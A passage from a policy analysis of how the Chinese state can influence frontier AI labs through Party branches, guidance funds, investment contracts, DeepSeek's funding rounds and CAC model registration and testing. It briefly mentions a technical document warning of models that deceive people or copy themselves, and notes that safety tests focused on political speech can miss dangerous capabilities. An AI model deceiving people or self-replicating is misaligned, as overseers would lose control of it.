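The startup labs almost certainly have enough members to need a Party organization. The Party recruits heavily at universities, and students made up 822,000 of the 2.086 million people who joined in 2025. A 200-person lab where only one in 20 employees belonged to the Party would have ten members, more than three times the threshold.

Much less is clear about what Party organizations do inside Chinese AI companies. *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), by the US-funded broadcaster RFA, reported that DeepSeek had strong connections with the Party, partly because the investment partnership behind the lab was an official National High-tech Enterprise. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that status, which mainly brings a lower tax rate. DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, do not appear to have publicly described a Party branch, so outsiders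 cannot tell whether one exists or has any influence. It is also unclear whether Party organizations at Moonshot or Zhipu have ever discussed a model release or a chip purchase.

The Party wants to do more in such companies. In July 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council called for "new paths" for Party building in technology companies, according to Xinhua's report on the *Opinions on Strengthening Social Work in the New Era* (2026). The full Central Committee repeated the aim at a meeting later that year. Wu explains the aim and proposes that higher-level Party bodies supervise the Party organizations in some internet platform companies, depending on the companies' size and influence. Wu also wants closer contact with management at technology companies and more effort to win over leading researchers.

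Wu wants Party organizations in bodies such as professional associations and foundations to vet important activities, and wants the leaders of those Party organizations to also hold management posts. Wu does not ask Party organizations in private technology companies to review business decisions, which suggests that Party leaders are not yet seeking the same power over those companies. Wu also wants companies with both state and private shareholders to define their Party organization's role based on how ownership is divided. If Beijing applied this to DeepSeek, the state fund's small stake could become a reason to give a Party organization there more authority.

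### A command channel or a ritual

Party organizations could be a channel for orders that Beijing maintains in normal times but would use only in a crisis. The Party would already have members inside a lab, a secretary whose election it had approved, and rules obliging them to obey, so it could start giving orders without a new law or a share purchase. If higher-level Party bodies took over the supervision of important companies, orders from Beijing would also pass through fewer levels.

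Alternatively, Party work may be mostly a ritual that companies perform to be left alone. On this account, they provide a room, hold study sessions and appoint a trusted executive as secretary so that officials can report that the company has a Party organization. Tongzhou's idle organizations fit this account well, and ByteDance's 2018 promises fit it partly. The Ningbo committee does not fit it, because it gives its members practical help.

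For everyday business, the evidence favours the view that party organizations are largely ritual, though some companies find them useful. The evidence is much weaker for a crisis. A branch that spends years on study sessions still keeps a list of members and regular contact with the authorities. These may be more useful for gathering information than for giving orders, because the Party constitution requires lower organizations to report on their work. At Lantern, Party members could tell the district about an unusually powerful model before its release. They would find it harder to make the founder give up chips, since the founder controls their pay and promotion.

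The best evidence that Party organizations act as command channels would be a decision that a lab's managers opposed and its Party organization forced through. Minutes showing that the organization discussed a model release before the board did, and changed the outcome, would be nearly as strong. So would a Party secretary sent from outside to replace a company executive, or a new charter clause giving the Party committee the first discussion of major decisions. The clause would be the easiest to spot, at least in a listed company, because its charter is public. If a lab rejected a direct request from its Party organization and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the organization's role is mostly ritual.

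## How state investment funds work and what their money buys

Most of the state's money reaches technology companies through guidance funds, which are government-sponsored funds that invest in industries the state wants to develop. A startup that accepts this money gains a shareholder that answers to officials, and it often signs a contract that the fund can enforce against the founder personally.

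### Turning one yuan into ten

A ministry, province or city starts a guidance fund by choosing the industries it should support, setting a target size and promising part of the money. It then appoints a manager, either a private venture capital firm or a state-owned company, to raise the rest from banks, companies and other investors. These investors, known as limited partners, in principle leave the manager to choose the companies. Many guidance funds invest through smaller sub-funds, which buy shares in startups. The investors profit if the fund later sells those shares for more, ideally after the startup has listed on a stock exchange.

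Funds set up by local governments normally have to invest in particular places or sectors, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023). A city that puts 100 million yuan into a fund might, for example, require the manager to invest 150 million yuan in companies located there. The manager then has to persuade startups to move there or open a branch. Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture capital firm in Sichuan, complained in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2024), "I've turned into the Minister of Investment Promotion." Jin's investors used to be mostly private, but 90% of them now represent state capital.

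The national venture capital guidance fund, which the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched on 26 December 2025, shows how public money is supposed to attract other investment. The central government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes to mobilize 1 trillion, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The money passes through three regional funds, each worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Other investors can put money into the regional funds or the sub-funds below them.

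The table shows how one yuan of central money passes through these layers if all the central money goes into the regional funds, those funds hold 150 billion yuan in total, and the sub-funds reach 1 trillion yuan.

| Layer | From the layer above | Added by new investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund | – | 1.00 yuan from the central government | 1.00 yuan |
| Regional funds | 1.00 yuan | 0.50 yuan | 1.50 yuan |
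| Sub-funds | 1.50 yuan | 8.50 yuan | 10.00 yuan |

Sub-fund managers would therefore have to do most of the fundraising. Much of what they raise may also be public money. Official documents call this money "social capital", a term that includes money from state-owned enterprises and state banks, according to a translator's note to the State Council's 2025 rules for these funds. National auditors examined 235 guidance funds in 2016 and found that private capital made up only 15% of the money raised. Each yuan of public money had attracted about 0.18 yuan of private money, while local governments typically hope for two or three.

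### Promised sums and real ones

The NDRC introduced guidance funds in 2005 in a three-paragraph decree. Their number grew fastest in 2016, when governments created more than 400. By the end of 2021 there were 1,849, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). But Wei and colleagues found that only 26% had reached their target size and only 34% had made any investment.

These figures make the funds look somewhat worse than they were, because more than 61% were still raising money. By 2024, investors had subscribed 6.44 trillion yuan to 2,023 guidance funds, according to Zhang Chi of the rating agency Lianhe. Missing a target also doesn't waste money, since whatever a fund fails to raise is still available for other uses. But the missed targets mean that the headline totals greatly exaggerate what officials have to spend.

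A fund for big data companies in Guizhou, a poor inland province, is a clearer case of failure. The provincial capital and an insurance investment fund created it in 2016 and expected it to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind the big data strategy, moved to another post in July 2017. Wei and colleagues found no record of the fund making any investments by 2021. Guizhou had few businesses that needed big data services, and local officials have little reason to look after a predecessor's project.

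Richer places have had problems too. Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion yuan, and Fortune (2024) noted corruption scandals in earlier state efforts to build a chip industry. But guidance funds also backed the battery maker CATL and the display maker BOE, which became the largest companies in their industries. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which summarizes research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, 23% of it in AI-related companies. The researchers counted 1.4 million AI-related companies, so very little of this money can have gone to companies resembling frontier labs. It is unclear whether the resulting innovation was worth the cost.

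Beijing has tried to curb the worst practices at these funds. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) told local governments not to set up funds to lure companies, and encouraged them to reduce or drop local investment quotas. Counties now need approval from a higher level of government to start a fund. Under the rules, officials should also accept normal investment losses and not judge a fund by a single project or year. A year later, the NDRC and three other ministries added 14 measures on where funds should invest and who should manage them (Zhu, 2026, *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*).

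These rules reduce mayors' power more than the central government's. The State Council must approve any new national fund, and the NDRC is supposed to guide local governments' investment plans. If officials follow the rules, the funds will become more useful to Beijing for national priorities such as AI.

### The national AI fund

Unlike an ordinary guidance fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund did not start by looking for private partners. Its only limited partner is the semiconductor fund, which supplied its 60 billion yuan (Zhang, 2025). The semiconductor fund has 19 state backers, including the Ministry of Finance and six large state-owned banks. A state-backed company, Guozhi Investment, manages the AI fund.

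The fund's official purpose is to provide "patient capital", meaning money that can wait many years for a return. It focuses on young companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Because the fund has no private investors, the central government could probably steer it much more easily than a typical sub-fund with a dozen partners.

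But the fund is far too small to buy control of even a few leading labs at market prices, though it could buy minority stakes in several. DeepSeek's first funding round alone raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to The Information.

### How much of the market belongs to the state

State money now dominates Chinese private equity, which is investment in companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the commitments that the data provider Zerone tracked in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, attributes the shift partly to the retreat of Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth. The state's share can therefore rise without the state spending more.

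Other measures are lower. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* quotes a partner at Lighthouse Capital, an investment bank, who put the state-linked share of money in yuan funds at 41% in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. Of the roughly 250 deals that the law firm Han Kun (2026) handled in 2025, nearly 40% involved an investor with state ties, counting companies with only a minority state stake. The share was above 50% when the startup raised money through a company registered in China.

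Part of the gap arises because Zerone measures money that investors have promised to funds, while Han Kun counts deals, including those in dollars. In a count of deals, a small private investor can count as much as a huge state fund. A startup can also take money from a private venture firm without noticing that most of the firm's own investors are state bodies. Founders in China can still find private backers, but fewer of them are independent of the state than appear to be.

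### Rights over the fund and rights over the company

Officials can influence a guidance fund's choices even though limited partners are supposed to stay out of them. In a survey by the data company Zero2IPO, cited by Wei and colleagues, government finance departments or state-asset agencies acted as observers in 31% of the guidance funds, gave final approval to investments in 29% and sat on investment committees in 25%. The 2025 rules allow government departments to appoint observers and require funds to report their finances and major events to the ministries in charge of the relevant industries, so a ministry can receive information about a startup without owning any of its shares.

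Managers who displease state investors may lose their jobs. Caixin's *Ousted PE Executive Tests Power and Profit-Sharing in China's Mixed-Ownership Funds* (2025) describes a manager, Mao, who lost control of a firm running nearly 5 billion yuan of state-related capital, despite earning good returns. Mao accuses a former chairman of another investment group of misleading the authorities. The former chairman denies any personal motive and says he was carrying out his corporate and Party duties.

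A state fund's rights in a startup come from its investment contract. Han Kun's figures show the normal terms, though they cover private as well as state investors. In 2025, 83% of deals gave some shareholders, nearly always the investors, a veto over matters such as mergers, issuing new shares and changing the company's charter. Investors often appoint a director too, but in each of the past nine years founders' directors lacked a majority of board votes in only 2–5% of deals. An investor can therefore stop a founder from selling the company but would find it much harder to make the founder build a particular model.

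Drag-along clauses are common and matter more for a takeover, because they let investors force all the other shareholders to join in selling the company. By Han Kun's figures, about a quarter of onshore deals in 2025 had a clause that investors could use without the founders' specific consent, although many such clauses require a minimum price, a waiting period or a shareholder vote. If state funds held this right in an AI lab, they could in principle use it to sell the whole company to a state-owned enterprise.

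### Buy-back clauses

A buy-back clause lets an investor return its shares and demand its money back, with interest, if the company misses a target, usually a stock market listing by a set date. Han Kun found such clauses in 80% of its 2025 deals, the lowest proportion in nine years, and in 87% of onshore deals. The average interest rate was about 8% a year.

Suppose a state fund invests 100 million yuan in Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, on condition that it lists within five years. If Lantern misses the deadline, the fund can demand 140 million yuan, which is its investment plus five years of simple interest at 8%. If Lantern has only 60 million, the founder may owe the other 80 million. The company alone was liable in only about 10% of the onshore deals with buy-back clauses. In most of the others, the founders were also liable in at least some circumstances, though they often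 negotiated a limit tied to the value of their shares.

If a founder cannot pay, the consequences can include seizure of assets, nationwide travel restrictions and a place on a credit blacklist, according to Chen and Gao (2025) in *Venture Capital 2025*. China has no national personal bankruptcy law that would cancel the debt. Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) cites the law firm Lifeng Partners' analysis of hundreds of rulings, in which courts sided with investors over 80% of the time but few investors recovered the full sum. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court proposed keeping buyback agreements valid for unlisted companies, according to Liu Jing and Gao Xiya, two lawyers at Han Kun.

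State funds may demand redemption rights to protect their own officials rather than to gain power over founders. Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* cites a director at a state-owned investment group who said that funds often insist on the clauses merely to avoid liability, because they face constant audits and inspections. Officials who lose public money need to show that they tried to recover it. The clauses therefore make state investors more like lenders than the patient backers Beijing wants.

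Buy-back clauses could still become a means of control. Besides a missed listing, common triggers include losing an important licence and a regulatory change that makes the company's business illegal. The state could therefore trigger a buy-back through its regulators and then demand payment through its investment funds, though there is no known case of officials doing this to an AI lab. A lab with many eager investors could also refuse such a clause, while an ordinary startup that did so might struggle to raise money at all.

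### Whether fund managers want state money

The best evidence on how private investors see the state as a partner is a field experiment in *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023). Past deals don't show whether fund managers took government money because they wanted it or because they had no alternative. The experiment separated these motives by presenting managers with hypothetical investors.

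In late 2019, the researchers worked with Zero2IPO to get responses from 688 fund management firms, which together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each firm rated 20 hypothetical investors from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location, government ties and other features, and told managers to assume each investor was already interested in them. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

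| Investor's ties | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| Any level of government | −0.11 |
| Central government | −0.33 |
| Provincial government | −0.11 |
| Local government | +0.11 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

The average effect is small on a ten-point scale, but the researchers estimate that it equals giving up nearly $70 million of potential investment. The conversion is rough because it relies on comparing the effect with managers' preference for large investors. Private firms, especially the best performers, disliked government investors, while state-owned firms did not.

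In 2021, the researchers asked 361 of the firms what was wrong with government investors. The most common complaint was that they interfered in investment decisions after providing the money. The main attraction was support from local government, which may explain why managers did not mind local government investors. In a parallel experiment with 312 investors, however, having existing government backers raised a fund's rating more than any other feature, perhaps because those backers can help with permits and other official business.

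The experiment's participants were fund managers, not founders of AI labs, and it took place before private money became so scarce. Many managers who would have turned down state money in 2019 may now have to accept it. Still, the result suggests that the people best able to refuse state money find central government money, the kind the national AI fund offers, the least attractive. A leading lab might accept a small state stake for protection or easier approvals while raising most of its money elsewhere.

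### When investment becomes direction

State investment clearly directs the industry as a whole. It influences which technologies get money, and funding conditions about location can change where a startup opens its offices. Directing a particular company is harder. An ordinary minority stake lets officials block some decisions and learn about others, but gives them little power to order a lab to share its chips or drop a profitable product.

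A state fund would have more influence over a lab that ran short of cash and had no other source of funding. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a fund that could refuse to pay for the next one would have more power than its votes suggest. A buy-back clause would add to the pressure, because a founder who could not repay the fund might have to give up shares. Beijing could then gain control of the lab as a creditor, without announcing a takeover.

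## Who owns and votes in the frontier labs in 2026

State money has gone into at least three of the four startup labs, but by late 2026 it had brought few voting rights. The fullest public account of who owns the labs is *Built and Owned* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership. WireScreen collected its figures on 6 August, before DeepSeek's second funding round, so the DeepSeek row below draws on later registration records.

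| Lab | Founders' stake and votes | Big Tech investors | State-linked investors | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: about 67.4% of the shares and probably over 90% of the votes | Tencent, NetEase, JD.com, Meituan | About 5% of the shares; about 0.4% of the votes | Private; preparing to list in Shanghai |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% of the Chinese company; votes in the offshore parent not public | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | 18.1% of the Chinese company, all through funds and partnerships | Private; has reportedly filed in Hong Kong |
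| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | Tencent, Ant Group, Meituan | Government bodies 4.9%; Tsinghua University 3.5% | Hong Kong, since 8 January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of the shares; 72.1% of the votes at listing | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent | No figure | Hong Kong, since 9 January 2026 |

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company with 22.7% of its shares because some shares carry extra votes. If each of his shares had ten votes, the most Hong Kong allows, he would have about three-quarters of the votes. Even if a state fund bought every other share, Yan could still outvote it on ordinary resolutions.

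Zhipu is more exposed, since its founding group holds less than a third of the shares and has no comparable protection in WireScreen's account. But Jiang put its market value at $95 billion in June. At that price, government bodies and Tsinghua would need about $21 billion, more than twice the capital of the National AI Industry Investment Fund, to match the founding group's stake.

The other three labs are units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and have no shareholders of their own, so a state buyer would have to acquire the whole group or get it to sell the unit. A partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch-listed investment company with a little under a quarter of the shares. ByteDance, which is unlisted, said in 2023 that global investors owned about 60% of it and its founders and staff owned the rest. The state's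 special management shares give it no vote in any of these parent companies.

### Reading Moonshot's 18.1%

WireScreen's percentages are mostly "look-through" holdings, calculated by tracing each shareholder back to its own owners. Suppose a venture fund owns 10% of Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, and the city of Shenzhen supplied 30% of the fund's money. WireScreen would credit Shenzhen with 3% of Lantern, but the fund's manager would cast the votes, and Shenzhen might have no say in them.

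Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1% through these shareholders, including the national pension fund with 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the central SASAC with 1.3%. Because these stakes are indirect and the largest belongs to a fund that invests to pay pensions, the 18.1% is a better measure of the government's share of any profits than of its control over Moonshot.

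It may also leave out some state money. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5%), guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) separately, and warns against adding the first two together. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026) reported that a Beijing government AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and the state telecoms company China Mobile had all invested in Moonshot. This is compatible with WireScreen's finding because a state-run fund or company is not itself a government body.

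Moonshot also has an offshore parent, which Chinese filings don't cover. Yang's 51.8% is a share of the Chinese company, so under a variable interest entity (VIE) structure it may not match Yang's share of the profits. Estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot run from the mid-teens to 36%, and the company has confirmed none of them.

WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Tencent's co-founder Pony Ma and 1.0% to another co-founder, Xu Chenye, and treats both stakes as personal exposure. Together they make 2.7%, close to the roughly 2.8% that Tencent itself had invested in at the time. The two founders are probably the owners on paper of the Tencent companies that invested, in which case WireScreen's software has counted Tencent's stake as theirs.

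Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026). A prospectus would show who holds the voting rights. Moonshot is also reportedly considering dismantling its offshore structure, as the Shanghai startup StepFun did in April 2026 under pressure from regulators. Moving the shares onshore would make it simpler for a Chinese state body to buy them.

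### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek had taken no outside money before it began raising some in April 2026. Liang personally put in about 20 billion yuan, around two-fifths of the total. The press had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead, but the fund took part only indirectly, through 1 billion yuan from its offshoot, the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
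|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Liang | 20 billion | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and related investors | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State-linked investors | About 1 billion | About 28.5 billion |
| Valuation afterwards | 340–400 billion (reports differ) | About 615.5 billion |

*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) describes the unusual terms of the June round. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang managed, give up any vote in DeepSeek and keep their shares for five years. In return they got financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, both of which are normal for venture investors. Liang's team also insisted on checking who stood behind every fund. The AI fund was the only exception. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept its vote and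 was free to sell at any time.

The partnership separates ownership from votes. Tencent, CATL and the others supplied the money as limited partners, while the general partner, a small consulting firm called Hangzhou Chengce, runs the partnership and decides how it votes. Liang owns 99% of Chengce, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026). In July this first partnership, which DeepSeek's register lists as a shareholder, held about 8.52% of DeepSeek and the AI fund held about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

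The second round began within weeks, with a target of 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek doubled the target partway through because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it feared that an AI bubble might burst, according to The Information, as summarized in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC.

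The investors in DeepSeek's second funding round also got no votes. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the round kept the June arrangement, with 31 investors entering a new partnership, also run by Chengce, that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek.

The AI fund reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan, but it is not among the 31 institutions. It probably invested directly again and kept its vote on the new shares, although nobody has reported this. DeepSeek issued 3.471 million yuan of new registered capital, the nominal sum that determines each shareholder's percentage. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), the new partnership took 3.439 million yuan of it. The remainder, roughly 32,000 yuan, is almost exactly what the fund's money would have bought at the price the others paid.

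### From 27% of the money to 0.4% of the votes

State investors put about 1 billion yuan (2% of 51 billion) into the first round and 28.5 billion (27% of 105.5 billion) into the second. Across both rounds, they contributed 29.5 billion of the 156.5 billion yuan raised, or about 19%.

State investors own roughly 5% of DeepSeek. They supplied 27% of the money in its second funding round, but the whole round bought only 17.4% of the company, so they got about 4.7%. The AI fund also holds 0.23% from its first purchase, down from 0.28% because DeepSeek has since issued new shares.

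The investor list supports this estimate. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) gives each partner's share of the second partnership. China Mobile and CITIC Securities have 7.65% each, a fund linked to China Life has 4.8%, China Telecom 2.9%, two CICC entities together 1.9%, and a fund tied to the chipmaker SMIC 1.6%. These shares add up to 26.5% of the partnership, or 4.6% of DeepSeek, before counting the AI fund. The total also excludes state money inside the private venture funds on the list, so a full look-through figure calculated like Moonshot's would be higher.

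Of the state investors, only the AI fund has votes to go with its shares.

| Measure of the state's position in DeepSeek | Share |
|---|---|
| Money raised in June | 2% |
| Money raised in October | 27% |
| Money raised over both rounds | 19% |
| Shares in the company | About 5% |
| Votes, if they follow registered shares | About 0.4% |

Liang's stake fell from the 81.6% that WireScreen recorded to about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The new shares alone would have cut it to 67.4%, so Liang does not seem to have sold any existing shares. Including the two partnerships' combined stake, now about 24%, Liang has around 92% of the votes.

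### What the AI fund can do with its vote

The AI fund could propose at a shareholders' meeting that DeepSeek share its chips, but Liang could vote the proposal down. If the fund objected to Liang's plan to publish a new model's weights, shareholders normally wouldn't vote on the matter, since managers and directors make such decisions.

The fund also could not block the largest decisions. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, issue new capital, merge or dissolve. A group with just over a third of the votes could therefore stop any of these, but the fund has about 0.4%. Even if every state-linked investor recovered its votes, together they would have about 5%.

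The fund has some rights even when it is outvoted. A shareholder in a company like DeepSeek can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and can ask to inspect the accounts. The fund could learn how much DeepSeek was spending on chips and tell the ministries behind the fund. It can also sell its shares to another state body, though by law the other shareholders have the first chance to buy them unless the charter provides otherwise.

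A contract could also give the AI fund a veto, since vetoes are common in Chinese venture deals. No report mentions a veto or a board seat for the fund, but DeepSeek's investment agreements are private. Without either, the holding gives the state less control than its 1% share in Weibo, which comes with a board seat and vetoes.

### A step towards ownership, or money on Liang's terms

The rise in state money could be the start of a slow takeover. State investors' share rose from 2% of one funding round to 27% of the next in about four months. Some of these investors are huge companies that answer to the central government and could invest far more. China Daily describes state-backed investors as a "national team" gathering around a few AI companies, and quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, as saying they bring computing power and data as well as capital.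 A lab that came to depend on China Mobile's data centres might find it hard to refuse the company a vote in a later round.

The AI fund's exemption is better evidence for this reading than the size of the state's investment. Tencent invested ten times as much in June and got no vote. Liang refused votes to every commercial investor but made an exception for the central government's fund, which suggests that either the fund insisted or he thought it wise to offer.

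Otherwise, the terms of the October round suggest that DeepSeek could choose its investors. 杨 reports that some investors asked for better terms and learned that they could not negotiate. DeepSeek rejected one investor that several funds had wanted to bring in. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining the partnership structure. If Beijing had ordered state companies to gain some control over DeepSeek, they would probably not have accepted non-voting shares, and a state investor would not have stayed out because of the structure.

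DeepSeek also needed the money, because chips were getting more expensive and ByteDance and Xiaomi were hiring away its researchers. The state investors had commercial reasons to take part. CITIC Securities, which put in about 8 billion yuan, is preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and could sell DeepSeek's models with it.

Repeating the October round would not give the state a majority. Suppose DeepSeek sold another 17.4% of itself in each new round and state investors always supplied 27% of the money. Their stake would rise from 5% to about 9% after one more round and 12% after two, but it could never pass 27%, because each round would also dilute their existing shares. To gain control by investing, they would need to supply most of the money in several large rounds and get votes with their shares. Neither has happened, so for now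 the evidence suggests that DeepSeek was raising capital on its own terms.

Liang's control protects DeepSeek from its other shareholders but not from pressure on Liang himself. If officials persuaded or forced him to hand over Chengce and a majority of the shares, the state would control DeepSeek without buying out Tencent or anyone else. To control Zhipu, the state would have to deal with eight founding shareholders and a stock exchange.

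DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, could again change who owns and votes its shares. It would end the five-year lock-up early and let state funds buy voting shares on the open market, though Liang could keep a majority. The company reportedly plans to submit its prospectus by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. The prospectus should show whether the AI fund has a veto or a board seat, and whether China Mobile and the other state investors will get votes once the shares trade.

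## Control through model registration, chip supply, foreign deals and travel permits

Liang Wenfeng can outvote every other shareholder in DeepSeek, but officials can still deny its chatbot a permit or stop its engineers from leaving the country. They have such powers over any lab, whoever owns it. Most of these powers let officials block what a lab wants to do. It matters for the direction view whether Beijing can also use them to make a lab do something it would not have chosen to do.

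### What the CAC tests before a chatbot opens

Article 17 of the generative AI measures of July 2023 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public. Older rules for recommendation algorithms let companies register up to 10 working days after launch. For generative AI, the CAC added a second, much harder procedure before launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by Bit Wise, reconstructs this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

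Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, has a new model. It first registers the algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. It also gives the provincial CAC office accounts to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, Lantern adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, though this process can go on for a long time.

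A national standard describes the tests that companies run on their own models. The May 2024 draft, explained in Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of 2,000 questions. A model must refuse more than 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Provincial offices often expect more, so NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

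The draft mainly addresses political speech. An earlier technical document also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but the draft dropped that passage. Officials do not publish their own tests, which might cover these abilities, but the insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the priority. A model with dangerous hacking skills could therefore pass if it gave approved answers on political topics such as Taiwan.

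By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Another 481 applications had completed a lighter registration, mostly for products built on a model someone else had already filed. Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more full filings in March and April. Foreign companies have to file too, and Apple Intelligence completed its filing in July, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*.

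Beijing city officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is a long wait for labs only about three months behind their American rivals, but it delays only the public launch in China. Lantern could continue its research and sell the model abroad in the meantime.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Lawyers told Angela Huyue Zhang that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local office. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's account of repeated testing supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots in 2024, although the procedure kept changing and varied by company.

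The CAC can also order changes after a launch. In April 2026 it found that ByteDance's apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina had failed to label AI-generated content, and local regulators were to make them correct this, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). The same month, the CAC began a campaign against unregistered models and other abuses. In Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), it reported acting against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase. It also praised DeepSeek for screening its training data for malicious samples and Zhipu for building a model to review conversations.

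The labs might have done some of this anyway, and the CAC was advertising its own success. Still, companies retrain models and hire reviewers to satisfy the regulator, so registration does more than block products. These demands concern how a product behaves, and there is no known case of the CAC using a filing to make a lab share its chips or change its research.

### Open weights and models that stay inside the lab

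The duty to file depends mainly on who offers the service to the Chinese public:

| What Lantern does | Likely duty under the generative AI measures |
|---|---|
| Opens a chatbot based on its own model to the public | Full filing, with official tests |
| Builds an app on another company's filed model without changing it | Lighter registration |
| Runs an open-source or modified model for the public | Full filing |
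| Publishes a model's weights for download | No clear duty |
| Uses a model only for its own work | None |

AppInChina, a company that helps developers enter the Chinese market, advises in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that anyone who independently runs an open-source model for the public will probably need a full filing. The duty to file therefore falls on the company that runs the downloaded model. If Lantern only published the weights, it would not clearly be offering a service. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would cover part of this gap.

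The CAC considers shared files within its reach, since its 2026 campaign took down nine open-source datasets. But it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so its power over open weights is useful only before publication, when the rules give it the least authority.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. This exemption matters more as AGI nears. Suppose Lantern trained a system that could do most of its researchers' work and used it only to design the next model. Under the measures, Lantern would not have to file with the CAC, even though this might be the most strategically important AI system in the country. Officials would have to learn about it some other way, for example from a Party member on the staff or from the data centre that rented Lantern its computers.

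### The CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC reportedly investigated two leading labs over conduct that no filing would have revealed. On 10 September, Anthropic published a 154-page report on the misuse of its Claude models, accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for distillation (training one model on another's output).

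According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the accusations cover roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million and Moonshot for about 23 million. DeepSeek's 12.1 million took place within 14 days in July. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on China, so it is not a neutral source.

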